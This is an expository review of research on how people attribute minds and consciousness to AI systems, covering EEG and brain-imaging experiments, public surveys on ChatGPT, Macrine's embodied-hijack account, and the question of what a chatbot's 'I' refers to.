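Forty people took part, 33 of them women, with an average age of 23. Each first introduced themselves to a stranger on camera. The researchers then told them that the stranger would evaluate their personality, as would two AI systems using a transcript of the recording. One system was ChatGPT, and the other was AICA-2, a fictitious system supposedly capable of conscious processing. Participants had to sign a usage agreement for AICA-2.

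During the recording, participants saw an adjective and then a coloured circle, which showed whether the evaluation was positive, neutral or negative. The feedback was actually random, and nobody had evaluated them. After each block of 20 adjectives, participants answered ten questions about the extent of the source's abilities, such as planning and feeling.

The table shows how much the sources differed, in standard deviations:

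| Comparison | Rated consciousness | EPN, left side | LPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger above ChatGPT | 2.37 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Stranger above AICA-2 | 2.00 | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.28 |
| AICA-2 above ChatGPT | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |

Participants rated AICA-2 as only slightly more conscious than ChatGPT and far less conscious than the stranger. On the left side of the head, the EPN was larger for AICA-2 than for ChatGPT and did not differ detectably between AICA-2 and the stranger. The LPP was larger for the stranger than for either AI.

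The EPN result is the most striking because it could mean that the brain at first treats a supposedly conscious AI like a person, but it is also rather fragile. The difference between AICA-2 and the stranger has a margin of error of about 0.13 either way, so the stranger's EPN might have been larger than AICA-2's by nearly as much as AICA-2's was larger than ChatGPT's. Peters and colleagues had also planned to test the right side of the head, where the source of the feedback made no significant difference.

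In an analysis they had not planned, Peters and colleagues found that participants who rated AICA-2 as more conscious relative to ChatGPT tended to have a larger EPN for AICA-2 relative to ChatGPT. The correlation was −0.43, which is negative because a larger EPN is a more negative voltage. With 40 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.13 and −0.65. They found no such relationship for the LPP.

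The average EPN responses don't fit the idea that the EPN reflects how conscious people think a source is, even though the correlation suggests it. The gap in rated consciousness between the stranger and AICA-2 was more than five times the gap between AICA-2 and ChatGPT, yet the EPN for AICA-2 was close to the EPN for the stranger. The LPP fits the ratings much better, since the response to the stranger differed from the responses to both AIs.

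The EPN may partly reflect novelty. Everyone had heard of ChatGPT, while AICA-2 was new and mysterious and came with a form to sign. Some participants may also have found a conscious AI unsettling, as people in Gray and Wegner's experiment did with a computer that could feel. Novelty or unease could attract attention. People who took the description of AICA-2 more seriously might then have rated it as more conscious and paid it more attention, which would produce the correlation. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that familiarity could have affected the results, but point out that people may also feel closer to a system they know.

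The paper mentions other limitations. Participants met the stranger but only read about the AIs, which gave the stranger an advantage unrelated to what people believe about humans in general. This is less worrying because earlier experiments found a stronger response to human feedback even when participants met nobody. Random feedback may also have seemed implausible, and people may be quicker to dismiss a machine that gets them wrong. Nobody has validated the ten questions as a measure of attributed consciousness. Participants also did not say which adjectives they thought described them, so the three sources may have differed in how often they contradicted participants' views of themselves.

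In another exploratory analysis, Peters and colleagues examined responses at sensors further forward, between 400 and 700 milliseconds. The response was largest for the stranger, smaller for AICA-2 and smallest for ChatGPT. Krach reported the same graded pattern, but Peters and colleagues chose these sensors after looking at the data and say the finding needs replication.

Participants rated criticism from the stranger as no more unpleasant than criticism from an AI, and praise from the stranger as no more pleasant. The difference between their brain responses to praise and criticism didn't depend on the source either. Participants found feedback from the stranger more arousing, but there is no sign here that they cared more about a person's opinion of them than an AI's.

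### No category, or a weaker response?

People usually respond less to a machine than to a human in these experiments. Someone who thinks people have no mental category for synthetic beings could cite this as evidence. On this view, the mentalising regions evolved to deal with people, and a machine produces only a faint, accidental response, as a blurred photograph might in a brain region for faces.

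But the mentalising regions also responded less to a person following a script than to a person trying to win, so a weaker response doesn't show that people lack a category for their opponent. The response depends on what there is to work out, and an opponent with no strategy gives a player little reason to think about its mind. The earlier comparisons between humans and computers usually gave the computer no strategy, so the weaker response to it is roughly what we should expect even if people can represent artificial minds perfectly well.

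Abu-Akel's experiment is the strongest evidence against the idea that human social cognition has no entry for synthetic beings. When participants believed that their opponent was thinking, the mentalising regions became more active, apparently for computers as well as for people. The gaze experiments that Wykowska and colleagues describe suggest the same, since a change in belief was enough to make a robot's eyes as effective as a person's. Both results fit a single system whose response varies in strength with cues and beliefs. Human opponents still produced more activity, so being human seems to have some effect of its own, but this is a difference in degree within regions that respond to both.

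A graded average does not prove that each person's response is graded, or that people have a separate category for machines. If a player treated BARTHOC as a mindless machine in half the games and as a child in the other half, his average brain activity would fall between the two, just as it would if he thought of it as something in between. The group average would also fall between them if half the players always treated it as a machine and the other half always treated it as a child.

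To find a separate category, researchers would have to look at the pattern of activity as well as the amount, as Gomez and colleagues did with the Pokémon players. Krach, Abu-Akel and Peters compared only how strongly each region or group of sensors responded. Two opponents might produce the same amount of activity in the TPJ even if players represented them quite differently.

The experiments provide even less evidence about the accuracy claim. Every opponent moved at random, so any strategy the players detected was imaginary. Krach's participants were wrong to think that BARTHOC was more competitive than the laptop, but they made the same mistake about the man.

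## Chatbots: what people attribute to language models

The machines in the brain-recording experiments played games, moved their eyes or gave ratings, but none of them held a conversation, which is almost all that a chatbot such as ChatGPT does. A chatbot runs on a *large language model*, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict how a text will continue. Freire and colleagues recount Descartes's view that using words sensibly in any situation was the only reliable outward sign of thought, and that no machine could do it. Chatbots now do it well enough that people disagree about whether chatbots have minds.

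### A robot called Kismet

Psychologists were asking the public about machine minds well before chatbots became fluent. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) reports surveys in which visitors to a website compared 13 characters, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey applied one question, such as which of two characters was more able to feel pain, to all 78 possible pairs. 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys.

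The researchers then looked at which of 18 mental capacities tended to go together. Hunger, fear, pain, consciousness and seven others formed one dimension, experience. Self-control, memory, planning and four others formed a second, agency. People saw God as having a lot of agency but little experience. They also gave Kismet more agency than experience. Guingrich and Graziano (2024) note in *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* that people are generally readier to credit robots with agency than with experience.

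Agency and experience were linked to different moral judgements. The more agency a character had, the more people thought it would deserve punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82). The more experience it had, the more painful they thought it would be to harm it (0.85). This pattern suggests that people would have blamed Kismet more readily than they would have pitied it.

The survey compared pairs, so it produced only a ranking. If everyone had thought Kismet felt a little pain and frogs felt more, Kismet would still have ranked near the bottom. Its low score for experience therefore doesn't mean people thought it felt nothing.

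### Two-thirds of Americans

In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, Colombatto and Fleming (2024) surveyed 300 US residents, chosen to roughly match the population in age and gender. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reports that participants said how often they used AI and read a short description of ChatGPT. They then rated its capacity for subjective experience and for other mental states, such as planning, reasoning and feeling emotions.

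A third of the participants said that ChatGPT definitely did not have subjective experience. The other two-thirds thought it might have at least some, though some of them may have thought this very unlikely. The survey therefore doesn't establish Colombatto's claim, in a statement from the University of Waterloo, that "for most of the general public, AI consciousness is already a reality".

This also weakens Colombatto and Fleming's contrast between the public and experts. They say that experts consider language models highly unlikely to be conscious. But an expert who thinks something is highly unlikely shouldn't call it definitely false, so a careful expert who took the survey might have been among the two-thirds.

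The answers seem to reflect more than a reluctance to say "definitely". People who attributed more subjective experience to ChatGPT also tended to attribute to it more of the mental states that usually go with experience, such as emotions.

People who sensed more of a mind in ChatGPT also tended to use it more. Colombatto told Imprint, a student newspaper, that she and Fleming had expected frequent users to come to see ChatGPT as a tool instead. The finding is a correlation, and people who sense a mind in ChatGPT may use it more because they enjoy talking to it more. But Reinecke describes another survey in which people anthropomorphised ChatGPT more after reading transcripts of its conversations, although the researchers had told them that a language model wrote the replies. That suggests the language itself has some effect, at least for a few minutes.

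Familiarity may have other effects over a longer period. Young Americans anthropomorphised a simulated language model less than their elders did, and they had probably used chatbots more.

### "I might be wrong"

More recent research tells us more about why people attribute consciousness to chatbots than about how many do. *AI models as consciousness attributors* (2026) summarises a survey in which people judged dialogue written by language models. Reflecting on its own thinking or expressing emotion made a model seem conscious more than appearing knowledgeable did. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* (2026) cites phrases like "I might be wrong" as examples of such reflection, and adds that references to a personal past have a similar effect.

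The same cue made some participants think a model was more conscious and others think it was less conscious. This is hard to explain if people just have an inherited detector for signs of emotion, since that should push everyone in the same direction. Someone who thinks a chatbot is less conscious because it claims to be sad may be reasoning that it got the words from people who were sad. If so, she is using knowledge of how this kind of machine works, as we would expect from someone starting to form a category for it.

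*Growing reports of conscious AI from chat interactions* says that people increasingly report chatbots that seem conscious. This may only be because many more people now use chatbots. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports that many laypeople believe sentient AI already exists or will exist before 2030, but that people still perceive less mind in AI systems than in living things. Many people therefore won't rule out that a chatbot has experiences, but it is much less clear how many are convinced that one does.

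People with technical knowledge can become convinced that a language model is sentient. In 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine was chatting with LaMDA, a language model the company was developing, to check it for discriminatory speech. Reinecke recounts that Lemoine came to believe LaMDA was sentient and that Google was depriving it of its rights as an employee. Google denied this.

### Feeling and self-government

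LaMDA's supposed sentience and its supposed rights as an employee are separate matters, since something could feel pain without being autonomous (able to govern itself). Pauketat and colleagues tested whether people distinguish sentience (the ability to sense and feel) from autonomy. In four experiments with 2,702 people in total, the researchers described an AI as autonomous, sentient, both, or neither.

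Describing the AI as sentient did more to make people think it had a mind and to increase their moral concern for AI, while describing it as autonomous did more to make them feel that AI was a threat. This suggests that people distinguish between autonomy and sentience. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) also distinguish the experience that people attribute to language models from the intelligence they attribute to them.

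But people who read that the AI was sentient also saw it as more autonomous. People who read that it was autonomous also saw it as more sentient, though this effect was smaller.

This asymmetry makes sense if people are drawing on what they know about animals and machines. Every animal they know to have feelings also moves about and pursues things on its own, while many machines, such as lifts and washing machines, run by themselves without showing any sign of feeling. The expectation that anything with feelings also acts on its own could come from an inherited category *animal* or from experience with animals such as pets. It might be wrong about an AI, because nothing obviously prevents a program from having feelings without any control over what it does.

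People found autonomy more threatening, whereas in *Feeling robots and human zombies* the computer with feelings was the more unnerving one. Both findings could be right, since something can be unnerving, like a corpse, without being much of a threat.

The participants read descriptions and didn't talk to the AI. Their answers show that people can think about autonomy and sentience separately when someone else has separated them, but people talking to a fluent chatbot have to separate the two themselves.

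### What people say about Ray

All of these studies relied on people's stated opinions. An experiment by Jaime Banks, which Guingrich and Graziano describe, compared such *explicit* attributions with *implicit* ones, the views about a machine's mind that people's unprompted explanations imply.

Banks recruited 469 people online and assigned each of them to one of four characters, all called Ray: a human and three robots that varied in how humanlike they were. Participants took five tests of whether they understood Ray's behaviour in terms of mental states. One was the Sally–Anne test, a false-belief story psychologists use with children. In the usual version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child says where Sally will look for it. Trained raters read the answers and noted whether participants explained behaviour by referring to mental states. Banks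 also asked participants directly whether Ray had a mind and how confident they were.

People attributed mental states to the humanlike robots in their explanations, but this was unrelated to whether they said Ray had a mind. *The robotic mentalist* (2022) suggests that people may interpret robots and humans similarly without thinking about it, and that most of the difference appears when they think about the question explicitly.

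An inherited social mechanism would presumably show itself in how people interpret behaviour before they have considered what a machine can be. Their answers to questions about Ray's mind also depend on what they mean by "mind", what they have read about AI, and whether they are worried about looking foolish. Colombatto and Fleming's survey therefore does little to refute the response claim, just as a survey in which every American said that chatbots have no minds would do little to support it.

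However, an implicit response is not necessarily inherited. People practise explaining each other's behaviour by beliefs and wishes from early childhood, so they may explain a robot's behaviour the same way out of habit, as Nass and Moon argued about politeness. They may also be using mental words as shorthand. A driver who says that the satnav thinks she is in a field doesn't necessarily believe that it has thoughts. In the Sally–Anne test, people could reasonably expect a robot to look in the basket just because nobody had updated its records.

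Failing to find a relationship doesn't prove there is none, especially when one measure consists of a yes-or-no question and a confidence rating. Banks's agents were robots, not chatbots. *On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots* (2024) applies the same distinction to chatbots and says that people sometimes implicitly treat them as having humanlike minds while explicitly denying it.

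### Practising on a machine

Guingrich and Graziano suggest that when a chatbot seems conscious in the way a human is, it activates the schemas people use for human minds. A *schema* is an organised set of expectations about some kind of thing or situation, which affects what people notice and how they act. If they are right, the way people treat a chatbot could carry over into how they treat each other, whether or not the chatbot is conscious.

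Some of their evidence comes from researchers who followed 18 families with a voice assistant for an average of 58 weeks. One father said that when he doesn't listen to his son, the boy starts shouting aggressively, because he thinks that what works on Google will work on his father too. This looks like carry-over, but the boy may just have learned that shouting gets results, which he could learn without thinking that Google was conscious.

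Guingrich and Graziano argue that researchers can test whether perceived consciousness causes people to carry over their treatment of chatbots to other people. In one possible test, people would spend a week giving curt orders to a chatbot that seemed conscious to half of them and not to the other half. Everyone would then work with a stranger. If the human schema causes the carry-over, people whose chatbot seemed conscious should be curter to the stranger than the others. If the type of chatbot made no difference, habit would be a better explanation.

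The same experiment could also test the learning claim if participants later used an unfamiliar chatbot. If they were curt with it but as polite to the stranger as before, this would suggest that they had developed a schema for chatbots separate from their schema for people.

The researchers would have to make one chatbot seem more conscious without also making it friendlier or more talkative, since either difference could itself affect how polite people are. They might try changing only its description, but this doesn't always work. Guingrich and Graziano report an experiment in which 134 people saw either a text chatbot or a humanoid robot with a woman's face, and read that its program was either simple or complex, with empathy and emotions. People attributed more mind to the robot than to the chatbot whichever description they read.

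### A living body behind every voice

Macrine (2026) also argues in *The Embodied Hijack* that a chatbot's appearance matters more than how it is described. She disputes the usual evolutionary explanation of anthropomorphism, that an over-sensitive agent detector misfires. She thinks this explains why people react to a chatbot immediately, but not why they keep reacting after they have learned and accepted that it has no mind, or why the reaction gets stronger as the systems improve.

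Macrine's alternative starts from a regularity she calls the *evolutionary invariant*. Until very recently, anything that could keep up a fluent conversation was a living body that could go hungry, get hurt or die. She considers possible exceptions, such as puppets, masks, writing and recorded voices, but each has a person behind it, and none can hold a conversation in real time without one. Human brains therefore came to expect a living agent behind fluent speech. When a chatbot replies sensibly, the brain infers that someone is there, because that is the most probable cause of what it perceives.

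An invented example shows why this inference would be so strong. Suppose you think it equally likely that there is or isn't a living speaker behind a door. A living speaker would hold a fluent conversation nine times out of ten, while anything else would do so one time in a million. If you then have a fluent conversation through the door, the odds that a living speaker is there are (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.000001), or 900,000 to 1. Now suppose that chatbots exist, and that non-living things behind doors also hold fluent conversations nine times out of ten. A fluent conversation is then no evidence of a living speaker, and the odds stay even.

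The argument depends on whether people can revise the figure of one in a million. Macrine thinks that telling people about language models changes what they say but not the expectation that guides their perception during a conversation. Even if she is right, using a chatbot every day may have a different effect. It provides thousands of examples of fluent language without a living speaker, and if the brain learns by correcting its predictions, as some theories hold, we would expect it to learn something from them. A defender of Macrine could reply that a conversation that goes well contains nothing to correct, since the chatbot behaves as a living speaker would. Macrine accepts that experience might weaken the expectation in some people.

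Macrine's explanation has an advantage over the hair-trigger detector, for which the experimental evidence is weak. A hair trigger matters most when the evidence for an agent is faint, but an hour-long conversation with a chatbot about one's divorce provides a great deal of evidence. It is less clear that Macrine has shown the detector isn't misfiring. Birds that avoid hover flies are also making a good bet, because most insects with those stripes sting, but their wasp detector still mistakes the fly for a wasp even when it works as it should.

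#### Predictions and evidence

Macrine makes three predictions and says what would count against each. First, anthropomorphic reactions should persist when people know that the system has no mind. If long-term users came to treat chatbots less and less as agents, that would be evidence against her account. Second, the reactions should get stronger as systems become more fluent. Third, they should depend on how the system behaves rather than on what people believe about it.

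Macrine suggests testing the last prediction with a single language model that has two interfaces, one with text only and the other with a synthetic voice that says "I". Participants would first confirm that they understood neither was conscious. She predicts that they would describe the two systems the same way afterwards, but that during the conversation they would trust the voice more, confide in it more, and excuse its mistakes more quickly.

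The existing evidence fits Macrine's account less neatly than she claims. She says the account predicts exactly what Colombatto and Fleming found, because frequent users attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT. But those users were answering an explicit question, and her account predicts that explicit judgements will follow what people know. She also cites an experiment with 2,165 people in which adding a synthetic voice to a language model raised its scores for anthropomorphism and made its information seem more accurate. This supports the idea that cues matter, but it doesn't show the split she predicts between what people say and how they react.

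Some of the brain recordings seem to count against Macrine's third prediction, because people's responses to random moves and feedback depended on what they believed about the source. She could fairly reply that her account covers only systems that converse. That restriction would make it compatible with people no longer being polite to desktop computers.

#### Are the users wrong?

Macrine thinks that people who see an agent in a chatbot are making a mistake, because a language model does nothing to keep itself in existence and has nothing at stake. She classes it with a thermostat in this respect. But she also distinguishes several forms of agency, and says that current chatbots have two of them, the ability to make things happen and the ability to solve problems in a goal-directed way. By her classification, a user is right to think that a chatbot is working towards an answer, but wrong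 to think that it needs anything.

She also leaves open whether her argument applies to systems that combine a language model with lasting memory, tools or the ability to act for long periods. Many systems now in use have some of these features.

If Macrine is right, warnings that a chatbot isn't conscious will barely change how people react to it. She recommends changing the interface instead, for example by having the chatbot write "The model outputs" rather than "I think". She points out that people see less of an agent in a program that completes their code than in a chatbot, even if both run on the same model.

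### Who is "I"?

Engineers know what information a chatbot has and where the system stores it, so questions about memory and identity are a fair test of the accuracy claim.

Suppose Priya tells a chatbot on Monday that her son is allergic to nuts, and it replies, "I'll remember that." On Tuesday she opens a new conversation and asks for a birthday cake recipe. If a friend had made that promise, Priya would expect a recipe without nuts. Whether she should expect the same from the chatbot depends partly on what its "I" refers to.

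The thing Priya is talking to could be the conversation. Whenever she sends a message, the software gives the language model the text of the conversation so far, and the model continues it. Monday's text mentions the allergy, so replies in that conversation can take account of it, but Tuesday's text doesn't mention it. People assume that whoever they are talking to will still be around tomorrow with roughly the same memories, and that assumption fails when Priya starts a new conversation. She can also edit an earlier message and continue from there, which creates two conversations with the same beginning. This can't happen to a person.

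The "I" could instead be the model, which is essentially a very large file of numbers fixed by training. Copies of this file may be producing replies in thousands of conversations at once. The model still exists on Tuesday, but Priya's message didn't change any of its numbers, so it never learned about the allergy. The company might use her conversation to train a later model. We normally assume that someone can follow only one conversation at a time and knows what was said in it, and neither is true of the model. The students who remembered the supercomputer Uncomp moving from place to place were making a similar assumption.

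"I" could also refer to a character. Macrine cites a proposal by Murray Shanahan and colleagues that we should think of chatbots as playing roles. Companies train a model to write as a helpful assistant with a particular name and manner, but if Priya asks for a pirate, it will write as a pirate. On this reading, the model produced "I'll remember that" because a considerate assistant would say it, and it might have done so even if nothing was going to store the information. People normally assume that the speaker is also whatever produces the words, but here the speaker is the assistant and the model produces the words. The company can even replace the model and keep the assistant, as a theatre can keep Hamlet and change the actor.

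| | A person | One conversation | The model | The character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will it know tomorrow what you told it today? | Usually | Yes, if you return to it | No | Only if the software passes the information on |
| Is it talking to other people at the same time? | Rarely | No | Usually | The same character may appear in many conversations |
| Is it still the same "I" when it talks like a pirate? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, the pirate has replaced it |

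Many chatbots now have a memory feature, which saves notes and adds them to later conversations. If the software saved a note about the allergy, Priya will probably get her nut-free cake. Thinking of the chatbot as a friend would then help her predict this correctly, although the chatbot is more like a new doctor reading a patient's file. Thinking of it as a friend would mislead her again if she used her husband's account, which has no such note.

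Within a single conversation, people can often predict a chatbot well by thinking of it as they would a person. Shevlin, in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026), points out that we can predict what ChatGPT will say by thinking of it as a helpful and honest assistant with suitable beliefs and goals. The accuracy claim is therefore too sweeping if it means that people's representations of chatbots are useless for prediction. But there is also evidence of systematic errors. Macrine cites research in which people misjudged what language models could do because they took fluent answers as a sign of understanding.

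People can also learn where their model of human minds doesn't fit a chatbot. Programmers who build a chatbot with a language model often have to resend the earlier messages with every new one. If a programmer relied on the model to remember them, as a person would, her chatbot would forget her name from one message to the next, and she would soon find out why. Ordinary users can learn much the same thing by starting a new conversation and noticing what the chatbot no longer remembers.

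This is good evidence that people can represent such a system more accurately, at least when they have time to think and their mistakes have obvious consequences. It doesn't show that their unreflective reactions have changed, so the same programmer may still feel told off when the chatbot disagrees with her.
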